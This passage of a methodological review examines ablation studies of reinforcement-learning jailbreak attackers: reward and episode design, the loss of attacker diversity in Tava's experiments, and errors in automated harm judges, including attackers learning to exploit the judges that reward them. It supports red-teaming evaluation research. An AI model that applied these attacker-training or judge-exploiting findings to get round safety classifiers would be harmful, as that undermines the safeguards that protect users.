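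As with the reward, the evidence for the general claim comes from one family of models. Changing the episode length also changed how often the attacker starts from a fresh template, since in 10,000 steps it can complete 2,000 five-step episodes but only 200 fifty-step ones. If the code divides the dense reward by the maximum length, each step of a fifty-step episode also earns a tenth as much for the same reply. Either change could affect learning.

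Two other attackers gave mixed results when researchers varied the number of conversation turns, a related but different quantity. In *SEMA* (2026), allowing more turns helped against Llama 3.2 3B, one of the Amii targets, and a limit of seven turns did best among limits from one to ten. The attacker, a 3-billion-parameter model, may have been too weak to plan ten turns well. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one model to manipulate another that could use tools. Single-turn training peaked at 73.1%, and training with up to three turns peaked at 77.4%. That comparison used one run of each and gave the single-turn attacker a larger token budget, so the 4-point gap is weak evidence in either direction.

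### Where the study found no gain

Adding a once-per-episode bonus to the dense reward when the average similarity passed a threshold produced no visible gain on any target. Switching from PPO to DDQN, which learns to predict the reward each action will lead to and mostly chooses the action with the highest prediction, didn't change much either. The paper shows both comparisons as learning curves, without giving numbers for the differences.

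The spread between runs determines how large an effect these experiments could have missed. With the dense reward and PPO, the standard deviation across seeds was about 2 points. If the other arm varied as little, five seeds per arm would give a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4 points. If the other arm varied as much as the sparse-reward runs, the margin would be nearly ±8 points, and an effect would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of detection. The possible gains from dense rewards on Llama were about 4 points, so the experiments could have missed an effect of that size from a bonus or a change of algorithm.

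Colas and colleagues give an example of this from robot control. They compared two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each and found no significant difference (Welch's test, p = 0.1). They calculated that a test of that size had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they measured. With ten seeds each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

The Amii data might support a narrower claim. If both arms varied as little as the dense-reward runs and their averages were nearly equal, the 90% interval would be about ±2.6 points, narrow enough to claim equivalence within 3 points. A table of final scores would let readers check this.

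Another problem with the bonus experiment is the size of the bonuses, which were 10 and 20. By the appendix's definition, all the other rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, so even the smaller bonus was ten times the most the attacker could otherwise earn. The result is evidence against very large bonuses, but a bonus of 0.5 might behave quite differently.

A bonus that size also makes the dense reward close to a sparse one, since most of the reward then depends on passing a threshold. On Qwen, the dense reward did slightly better without the bonus, even though the sparse reward beat the dense one by 17 points. This may be because the bonus was given only once per episode and depended on average similarity, but the experiment doesn't test that.

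The comparison of algorithms also changed the network size, with 64 units per layer for PPO and 1,024 for DDQN. The team shows tuning results for both algorithms only on Llama 3B, with three runs per setting, so the settings may not have been the best for either algorithm on the other targets. These details make it hard to say that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter. They don't weaken the more modest conclusion that DDQN is a workable choice for this kind of attacker, because that only requires it to train successfully.

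Another test changed the reward by subtracting 1 from the similarity at every step. This makes all the rewards negative, but in episodes of fixed length it lowers every total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The attacker still did worse, especially against Qwen, probably because of how PPO learns from rewards of that sign or size.

### Results that agreed across targets

Two components had the same effect on all four targets. The first was the action set: adding five more ways to rewrite a template lowered PPO's performance on every target, and DDQN showed a similar trend. This is the study's best-replicated ablation. It is also a small factorial experiment, because it tests two action sets with two algorithms.

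The larger set contains every action in the original one, so an attacker with enough training could learn to ignore the additions. The finding is therefore about learning within this training budget, as the team acknowledges. The new actions may also have been worse on average, which would hurt an attacker that was still choosing almost at random. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, choosing at random among 17 actions scored 64%, compared with 74% for always using a single planning action. The trained policy reached 96%, so a large action set can evidently help an attacker that learns to use it.

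The other consistent result was that training on twenty requests did best against every target, ahead of 5, 50 and the full set of 520. If the number of requests made no difference and the targets were independent, there would be only a 0.4% chance of twenty doing best against all four. But the attackers for different targets may have used the same twenty requests, in which case an unusually easy set would help against every target. Drawing a new set of twenty for each seed would deal with this problem. Twenty was also the standard number in the other experiments, so the remaining settings may suit it better than they suit the other numbers.

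The helper model's effect, by contrast, depended on the target. Three helpers performed about the same against Llama and Tiny-aya, while a helper from the Qwen family did better than the others against Qwen. The standard set-up used that helper, which may partly explain the high success rates against Qwen in the reward table. Adapting the starting templates to each target improved results slightly.

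### What a crossed design would add

In its broader form, the paper's conclusion is that how researchers set up the problem matters more than the learning algorithm. This has some support, since changing the reward moved the success rate by up to 17 points, while PPO and DDQN looked similar. However, the team counts the number of training requests as an algorithmic choice, and it affected results on every target. Any ranking of components also depends on the options tested for each one.

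Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the components in isolation and leave interactions to future work. The interaction between reward and episode length is the most useful one to test first. Dense rewards and long episodes both seemed to help against Llama and hurt against Qwen, and the appendix's dense reward includes episode length, so the two results could have a common cause. For example, long episodes might hurt against Qwen only when the reward is dense, and a sparse reward with long episodes might do better against Llama than either recommended setting.

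Testing both rewards with episodes of 5 and 50 steps on all four targets, with five seeds per combination, would take 80 runs, as many as the study used to compare four episode lengths. If the spreads stayed about the same, the interaction between reward and length would have a standard error of about 4 points on a single target, by the interaction formula given earlier, and about 2 points averaged over all four. The experiment could therefore detect an average interaction of about 6 points but would miss moderate ones on individual targets.

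A few longer runs would help separate the effect of safeguards from that of training time. The team could train against Qwen with one safeguard, using both rewards, for as long as in the unguarded experiment. Ten runs would be enough to see whether a reversal as large as the original 17-point gap persists.

It would also help to test each attacker on targets other than the one it trained against. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against three targets and tested them on two to see how well the attacks transferred. If the attacker trained with the sparse reward does better against Qwen only because it exploits a weakness peculiar to Qwen, its advantage should shrink on other models.

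Some of the explanations can be tested without extra training. Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers should supplement performance comparisons with controlled tests of how an algorithm works, partly because useful ones exist for any computing budget. The team could count how often the sparse reward was zero early in training against each target. If their explanation is right, zeros should be most common against the Llama models and where safeguards are in place, and much rarer against Qwen and Tiny-aya.

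## A study of causes with one run per arm

In two studies from November 2026, Chris Tava investigated why trained attackers lose variety, a loss that Bullwinkel and colleagues had already reported in attackers trained with GRPO. Tava recorded when changes began and which attacks the training favoured at each step, which can't be learned by comparing finished attackers. The records are unusually detailed, but the study that compares possible causes has only one run per arm.

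### Three co-trained runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs with different seeds. In each round, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker received two GRPO updates and a smaller Phi-4 defender received one DPO update. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the defender's answer harmful and 0 otherwise, so it did not depend on how varied the attacks were.

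To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours after every update. For behaviour b after update u, let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of those attacks, taken over all pairs. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where update 0 is the untrained attacker and the sums run over behaviours. In Run 2, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which is an ADR of 0.60. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its starting variety, and an attacker that becomes more varied scores above 1. Because the measure only compares attacks on the same behaviour, an attacker could reuse the same eight approaches on every behaviour and still score well.

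| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR at round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR at round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 12 | 10 | 11 |

The runs ended with similar values but differed along the way. At round 4, Run 1 still had more variety than the untrained attacker, while Run 3 had already lost a fifth of its variety. Run 2 reached 1.66 after its second update.

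Tava had decided in advance to count a loss of diversity only if the ADR and its whole 95% interval lay below 0.75 and the attacker remained effective. All six checks at rounds 4 and 8 failed to meet this criterion, one by only 0.004. After update 22, the intervals of all three runs were below 0.75, and Tava decided to end training at round 12, partly for budget reasons.

Stopping a run when its results look right tends to make the final measurement too favourable. ADR fluctuates, and in Run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18. Tava took the final readings from newly generated attacks, but 47% to 74% of those texts also appeared in the previous set, so the readings were not an independent check.

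The stop only slightly weakens the claim that diversity fell, since the highest of the three final intervals ended at 0.70. A fourth co-trained run, from the next study, was at 0.55 after the same number of updates. The stop casts more doubt on the p-value of 0.004 that Tava calculated for an average below 0.75. Tava calls that p-value nominal and uses it only descriptively.

### Three arms and six possible causes

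For the follow-up in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three more attackers from one seed. The first co-trained with a defender as before. The second faced a frozen defender. The third faced a defender that learned, but had half the usual attacker learning rate. An iteration here is one attacker update.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
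|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ADR at iteration 24, newly generated attacks | 0.516 | 0.562 | 0.714 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava used these arms and the records of the three earlier runs to assess six possible causes:

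| Possible cause | How it would reduce variety | Tava's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender learns to block most attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Not required, but delays the loss |
| Success edge | Some kinds of attack work better even against a fixed defender | Present, source unknown |
| Reward reinforcement | Training makes successful attacks more likely, so the attacker writes more of them | Fits the records, but the causal link is untested |
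| Row cap | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may be unrepresentative | Ruled out |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Measurement | ADR falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks | Explains part of the loss |

The conclusion about defender adaptation comes from comparing the frozen and co-trained arms. At iteration 12, ADR was 0.395 lower in the frozen arm than in the co-trained arm (95% interval 0.270 to 0.520). By iteration 24 the gap was 0.033, and its interval included zero. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

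### Identical arms with different results

The interval at iteration 12 comes from a behaviour bootstrap, so it leaves out variation between training runs. These two arms show that this variation can be large. The defender's first update came after iteration 2, so until then both arms had the same settings and the same seed. Yet at iteration 2 the ADR was 0.915 for the co-trained arm and 1.074 for the frozen one, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The arms had separated at the attacker's first update, which moved the frozen arm's attacker about 86 times as far from its starting model as the co-trained arm's, measured by average KL.

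Companies that test changes to websites run the same check on purpose in A/A tests, which compare two groups of users who see the same version, so any difference is due to chance. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, simulated 5,000 A/A tests for each of about 50 kinds of user activity. If the method is sound, a 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in 5% of the tests. This held for most kinds of activity, but not for several others.

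Tava's arms provide only one such test, which a sound interval would fail one time in twenty, but the earlier runs provide more. At round 4, Run 1's interval of 0.99 to 1.18 didn't overlap with either of the other runs' intervals, although all three runs used the same method. At iteration 12, the four co-trained runs from both studies had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.891. Three of the six pairs differ by more than 0.125, the margin of error in the frozen comparison, so using that margin would have meant treating runs with identical setups as different.

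The spread between runs also shrinks as training goes on. Across the three earlier runs, Tava found that the standard deviation in ADR was 0.30 in the first two updates, 0.16 in the next six, 0.07 between updates 9 and 20, and 0.03 in the last four. These estimates are rough, but by the power rule given earlier, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 40 runs per arm with a standard deviation of 0.16 and about three with a standard deviation of 0.03. A short ablation saves computing time on each run but may need many more runs.

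### One frozen run against four co-trained runs

Tava also made a comparison that does include variation between runs. The four co-trained runs averaged 0.763 at iteration 12, with a standard deviation of 0.090. The frozen run, at 0.496, was 3.0 standard deviations lower. If 0.090 were the exact standard deviation of a normal distribution, a result at least that far from the mean would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

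But four runs give a poor estimate of the spread, and their average is uncertain too. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare one person with a small control group. Studies such as *A taste for words and sounds* and *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with Autism* use a modified t-test for it:

t = (x − x̄) / (s · √(1 + 1/n))

Here x is the single result, and x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the n controls. For the frozen run, t is −0.267 / (0.090 · √1.25), or about −2.65. With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.08, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.59 to +0.05.

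The estimated difference has also shrunk by about a third, from 0.395 to 0.267, because the co-trained run in the three-arm study had the highest ADR of the four co-trained runs.

This test assumes that results are normally distributed, that frozen runs vary as much as co-trained ones, and that all four co-trained runs are comparable. The last assumption is doubtful. The earlier runs each used a different set of training behaviours and a different untrained baseline. They averaged 0.72 at iteration 12, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the newer co-trained run was 4.9 standard deviations above their average, even though it used the same method. The modified t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for that difference.

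With only the three earlier runs as controls, the p-value for the frozen run falls to about 0.03. A comparison of ranks alone assumes much less. The frozen run was the lowest of five, which would happen by chance one time in five. In Tava's favour, iteration 12 was fixed as the main comparison before training began, so nobody picked it for its large gap.

The evidence therefore leans towards faster narrowing with a frozen defender. If the true difference is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.09, just two more runs with the defender frozen would give an 87% chance of a significant result.

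The evidence for a six-iteration delay is much weaker. That figure is the gap between the frozen run, which first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10, and the slowest of the four co-trained runs. The other three fell below 0.75 at iterations 10, 11 and 12. The average delay across all four is 2.25 iterations, with a margin of error of about ±9. Confirming a delay that small would take about 22 runs per arm, while confirming a real delay of six iterations would take about five.

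The claim that the two arms end at the same level is also uncertain. At iteration 24 the frozen run was 0.08 below the average of the four co-trained runs, give or take 0.13. In the newly generated attacks, the order of the two arms reversed.

Branching from a saved run, as Jordan and colleagues suggest, would have made the comparison much cleaner. Tava could have continued one attacker from iteration 2 against a learning defender and, separately, against a frozen one, then repeated this from several other saved attackers.

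### What one run can establish

The frozen arm does refute the idea that attackers lose variety only when the defender keeps changing. One clear exception is enough, and this attacker ended with 0.519 of its starting variety against a defender that never changed. The behaviour bootstrap interval, 0.465 to 0.578, is appropriate here because the claim is about this particular attacker. Newly generated attacks gave a similar result, and in the last four iterations, 80% to 92% of its training attacks began with the same four words. More runs could show how common such cases are.

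Other studies make it unlikely that this run was a fluke. In the three-run experiments by Liu and colleagues, attacks also became less varied when the attackers were trained against a fixed defender.

Defender updates could contribute to the loss even if they aren't necessary for it. In the co-trained arm, an adapting defender might add to the loss by blocking some kinds of attack, even though the reward would have caused a similar loss without it.

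The claim that defender updates don't prevent narrowing also has some support. All four co-trained runs narrowed, so the updates don't always prevent it, but four out of four is consistent with a true narrowing rate as low as 47%. Tava's defender also trained very little, with about 12 optimiser steps after every two attacker updates. The self-play attackers of Liu and colleagues stayed varied to the end of training against a defender that learned at every step. Their setup differed in several other ways, including private reasoning, but their result is still a good reason not to conclude that defender training can only delay the loss of variety.

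Tava discloses most of this. Its list of limitations begins with the single run per arm and cites the gap at iteration 2 as evidence of the problem. The paper also says that the intervals don't measure variation across seeds and that everything after iteration 12 is exploratory. However, the abstract and conclusion mention the delay without these caveats, and many readers will read only those two sections.

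### The row cap and large updates

Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 that carried a training signal. Tava found that the drawn attacks were 0.98 to 1.01 times as varied as the full set. The mix of strategies differed by 1.6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the cap didn't favour a narrow group of attacks.

The cap on attacks per update could have sped up narrowing even if the draw was fair. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model trained with GRPO could give any of three equally correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, the model settled on one. Chance made one answer appear more often, and GRPO amplified the imbalance. Smaller draws tend to have proportionally larger chance imbalances, so 512 attacks per update might narrow an attacker faster than 1,400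 would. Testing this would require an arm with a different cap.

Large updates aren't necessary for narrowing either. The half-rate arm had none and still lost 0.295 of its variety. As with the frozen defender, one example is enough to show this.

The large early updates may still explain the differences between arms. The frozen arm had the largest early updates and narrowed first, while the half-rate arm had the smallest and narrowed last. The frozen arm's two enormous updates came at iterations 1 and 2, before its settings differed from those of the co-trained arm. The earlier narrowing that Tava attributes to the frozen defender could therefore be a delayed effect of two unlucky updates. However, the attacker was more varied than the untrained one right after those updates, and it kept narrowing over the next ten iterations, when every update was small. Tava does not rule out that the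 two updates gave the frozen arm a head start.

### Longer attacks

Attacks grew longer in every run, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings regardless of topic. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With a smaller version of the embedding model that Tava used, average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words. Average distance therefore fell by 29%, which would give an ADR of 0.71.

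Tava's attacks grew less than that, from about 220 characters to between 258 and 431. The effect of length also depends on the text. Liu and Shu found that length hardly affected the same embedding model on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The size of the bias in Tava's data therefore has to be measured on Tava's own attacks.

For the three earlier runs, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length. The bands split the untrained attacker's pairs into equal thirds. Within each band, Tava compared trained pairs only with untrained ones, then combined the bands using the untrained attacker's proportions. The final ADRs rose from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three stayed well below 1, but none of the adjusted intervals lay entirely below the 0.75 threshold. A similar adjustment in the three-arm study had uneven effects:

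| ADR at iteration 24 | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Share of the loss that disappears | 29% | 11% | 46% |

The adjustment may be too small because the longest band has no upper limit, so trained attacks in it could still be much longer than the untrained ones they were compared with. In Runs 1 and 3, at least 92% of the trained pairs fell into that band from update 11 onwards.

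Attacks in run 2 grew by only 16%, while those in the other two runs roughly doubled in length, yet run 2 had the lowest final ADR of the three. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

The length-only placebo that Liu and Shu recommend would give a more direct answer. The test would mean replacing each trained attack with one of the same length from the untrained attacker, on the same behaviour, then recalculating the ADR. Any remaining fall would be due to length alone. The untrained attacker might have to write many more attacks to supply enough long ones, but the test would require no further training.

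### What the per-step records add

Removing the success reward would be an uninformative ablation, because an attacker with no other reward would have nothing to learn from. At every iteration, Tava stored each attack's embedding, its opening words, whether it succeeded and how much weight it received in training. These records show how the reward affected training.

From the first iteration, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. In the three earlier runs, this held at all 72 updates. Updates within a run are closely related, so this amounts to three agreeing runs, not 72 separate confirmations, as Tava points out. In Runs 1 and 2, the successful attacks were already less varied while the full set was still becoming more varied, so the narrowing of the full set can't have caused the difference.

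New attacks also did better when they resembled earlier successes. For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was about 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. Differences in difficulty between behaviours can't explain this result, because Tava compared attacks within each behaviour.

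The advantage of resembling an earlier success provides a second test of defender adaptation. It should shrink right after a defender update if the defender is learning to block whatever just worked. In the co-trained arm, the advantage was 14.1 points after an update and 12.7 points otherwise, and the interval rules out a fall of more than about 3 points. The frozen arm, which had no defender updates, served as a placebo, and the same split between odd and even iterations gave a difference of about 1 point. This test is more convincing than the comparison between arms because it compares iterations within one run, so the luck of that run affects both sides. However, it still covers only one lightly trained defender.

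The argument lacks evidence that rewarding an attack made similar attacks more common. Tava tested this indirectly by checking whether strategies that were overrepresented among successes became more common in the next iteration. The correlations were close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the three arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). Tava's labels sort attacks into only a few broad strategies, so they could miss changes within a strategy. Even so, the weak correlations are the main evidence against the explanation Tava favours.

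Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a yes-or-no reward has infinitely many best solutions, because a model that always succeeds gets the same reward whether its outputs are varied or repetitive. Adding a very weak KL penalty singles out one of these solutions, the starting model restricted to its successful outputs.

For an attacker, the ADR of that ideal solution would be the variety of the untrained attacker's successes divided by the variety of all its attacks. In the earlier runs, this ratio averaged between 0.73 and 0.87 over the first three updates, but the final ADRs were 0.60 to 0.64. The attackers seem to have lost more variety than they would have by keeping only what worked. The comparison is rough because few behaviours had two or more early successes. In one run, 15 of the 96 behaviours had that many at the first update.

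Tava suggests measuring how likely the attacker is to write a fixed set of attacks before and after an update. If reinforcement causes the narrowing, successful attacks and others like them should become more likely. The test would need only the saved models from each step.

Changing the reward would be a stronger test. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models that partly prevents the loss of diversity by giving correct answers less weight and leaving the weight of wrong answers unchanged. An arm that gave successful attacks less weight in the same way, run with several seeds, would test reward reinforcement directly.

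Such an arm would probably learn more slowly, so a fair comparison would have to match success rates as well as iterations. At iteration 12, for example, the half-rate arm had kept nearly all its variety, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded. When Tava compared the arms at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-rate arm's ADR averaged 0.75 and the co-trained arm's averaged 0.93.

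## Whether success rates and diversity scores measure the right thing

Training more attackers makes an ablation more precise, but it can't correct a success rate that counts harmless replies as successful attacks or a diversity score that gives gibberish a high score.

### How accurate automated judges are

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-weight models with five methods on 100 HarmBench behaviours. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, flagged some of the replies as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of those from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the rated replies, half of them harmful, and found them only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One was the HarmBench classifier, which Tava used both to reward attackers and to measure their success. On replies to unmodified requests, the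 classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Automated judges did much better in a later audit. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 400 replies, each labelled by three people, and the classifier was right 88.3% of the time. StrongREJECT's scoring rubric, run on a newer model, reached 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, reached 92.3%.

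Much of the gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. They labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in their test. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 200 of 1,000 replies, and half of those are harmful. If another judge correctly classifies 80 of the 100 harmful replies but only 30 of the 100 harmless ones, its accuracy on this set is 55%. If it also correctly classifies 98% of the other 800 replies, its accuracy on the full 1,000 is 89%.

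For an attacker that gets one try per behaviour, the judge's accuracy on all replies is the better guide. But some attacks make thousands of tries and count as successful if the judge flags a single reply, so their success rates depend on the kind of reply that Schwinn and colleagues tested. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because two percentages were swapped.

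Judges can also undercount successes. On 600 human-labelled replies, the judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 mostly difficult replies and found 494 successes, compared with 402 in the automated labels. A published success rate could therefore be too low or too high.

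### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that create one

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If both arms of an ablation have the same TPR and FPR, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the error rates from the *AI Security Leaderboard*, that factor is 0.764 − 0.023, or about 0.74, so a true effect of 10 points appears as 7.4. This error is fairly harmless because it shrinks the variation between seeds by the same factor, so the number of training runs needed hardly changes when seeds are the main source of noise. It matters more for claims of no effect, because a measured difference within 5 points could be a true difference of nearly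 7.

The danger is greater when the error rates differ between arms, as they might if an attacker without its KL penalty draws more garbled replies. Here is an invented case:

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 80% | 80% |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 5% | 25% |
| Measured success rate | 35% | 41.5% |

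The penalty truly adds 10 points but seems to cost 6.5. More seeds would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Judges make different errors on different styles of attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models graded the same 900 saved replies from a Qwen model. The share they counted as full compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Much of the disagreement came from attacks that wrapped the request in a story or a historical account. The reference judge found that 26 replies to fictional framing complied. A 21-billion-parameter model agreed on all 26, while two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters agreed on none, mostly treating such replies as evasive. If either of the smaller models were the judge, a diversity reward that led an attacker to try fiction would appear to make the attacker less successful.

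*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect for attacks that translate requests into less common languages. These attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Translation ranked best of eight attacks under the first method and worst under the second. Of the 50 replies the team read, 31 just translated the request back into English.

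Classifier errors may also increase with the success rate. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), agreement between a classifier and a recheck of its labels fell as success rates rose across 12 targets (r = −0.96). The most vulnerable targets were also the smallest and gave the least clear replies, so the high success rates may not be the cause.

The best way to find out whether judge error distorts an ablation is to measure the error separately in each arm. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this with 250 human labels across four conditions. Using the human labels would raise the success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lower it by 3.4 in another, but would not change the order of the main results. These estimates are rough because each condition had only about 60 labels. Still, the gap between those two conditions would change by 10.6 points, which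 is more than any difference in the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues, so a judge that is accurate enough for large effects may not be accurate enough for an ablation.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. In Tan and colleagues' co-training study, none of the four attackers succeeded against Llama more than 6.6% of the time. A false-positive rate a few points higher for one attacker could have changed their ranking.

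### When the judge also supplies the reward

An attacker trained on a judge's scores learns to do whatever raises those scores, including exploiting the judge's mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attackers that achieved high scores this way without solving the intended problem. If the same judge then scores the ablation, a component that only helped the attacker exploit the judge looks useful. Suppose two attackers, one with the component and one without, both truly succeed 40% of the time, and the judge counts every success. If the judge also accepts a third of the failures from the attacker with the component and a twelfth of the other's, their measured rates are 60% and 45%, and the component seems to add 15 percentage points.

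Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how a judge's error rate changes as a model trains against it, using school mathematics, where the true answers are known. Wang trained small language models with GRPO to write solutions that a frozen judge would accept. One judge accepted 68% of a model's answers on new problems before training and 100% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. The judge accepted 45% of wrong answers before training and 99% late in training. With the same model, even the strongest judge in the main experiments went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%. A judge's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts its error rate afterwards, and the same judge can end up with different error rates on two arms of an ablation that search at different speeds.

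Whether a run finds an exploit can also depend on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes an experiment in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds after the model found outputs, most of them empty, that the judge wrongly accepted. If half of all runs find an exploit, two arms with three runs each will differ in how many runs find one 69% of the time, even if the component makes no difference.

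Using the same model to reward attackers in training and to grade them afterwards doesn't always favour the full method. In the jailbreaking experiment by Beutel and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model graded success. It also supplied the entire reward for the plain baseline, but only half of the success reward for the versions with goal-specific rewards. The baseline had a success rate of 96%, compared with 79% for the final method, perhaps partly because the baseline was trained only on the grader's score.

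An attacker's measured gain is often smaller when the judge scoring it differs from the one used in training. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with rewards from language-model judges. Its success rate rose by 51 points on familiar kinds of goals, scored by a judge of the same type, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, scored by separate detectors. Either the new goals or the new scoring method could explain the smaller gain. Scoring the same saved replies with both methods would show how much the scoring method matters.

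Several teams have checked for this problem, with reassuring results. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used a separate judge for testing and found substantial agreement between its scores and people's. Liu and colleagues trained their self-play model with one family of judge and tested it with another, and 8 of 11 measures still improved. These checks support the claim that the whole method works, but they don't show whether its components would rank the same under a different judge.

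A second judge is also less independent than it may seem. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines a commercial judge that confidently rated 30 harmful replies as safe. WildGuard missed 16 of the same 30 and Llama-Guard-3 missed 15, whereas each would have missed about 3 if the errors were independent. Schwinn and colleagues found that when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. An effect may therefore persist under a second judge because both judges make the same mistake, although an effect that disappears is still doubtful.

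### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates supports a conclusion about which attack is better if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure them accurately. They cite a published comparison of an attack with an 89% success rate and one with 31%. The first rate counted the attack as successful on a request if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the second allowed only one reply per request.

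The arms of an ablation usually share their behaviours, target and judge, which avoids most such mismatches. But removing some components also changes the number of tries. If an attacker normally tries a prompt and then up to four revisions of it, removing the revisions also removes up to four chances to succeed. The ablated attacker should therefore get five separate tries. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests beat a one-reply attack by 32 points when it could use up to 25 replies, but lost by 50 when both had at most five. That change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack made, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

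Even with equal tries, ASR@1 and ASR@k can disagree about a component. In this invented example, an attacker without a diversity reward repeats one approach that works on half the behaviours:

| | Chance of success per try | ASR@1 | ASR@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 80% on half the behaviours, 0% on the rest | 40% | 50% |
| With diversity reward | 30% on every behaviour | 30% | 94% |

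The reward lowers one measure by 10 points and raises the other by 44. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the target's sampling temperature, which controls how random its replies are. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose steadily, because more requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one. ASR@1 suits someone who wants to know how often an attack works, and ASR@k suits a tester who can keep trying.

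False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a measured ASR@8 of 17% and an ASR@50 of 69%. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so the measured rates would be lower. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack with the most tries had the highest measured success rate against one Gemma model, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people found harmful. That correction leaves out the successes the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged replies.

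### Ceilings and small panels

A measure can't rank attackers that all score close to 100% on it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests against the Vicuna model, six of the eight attacks scored between 90% and 100% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Under the stricter language-model judge, the same six ranged from 6% to 100%.

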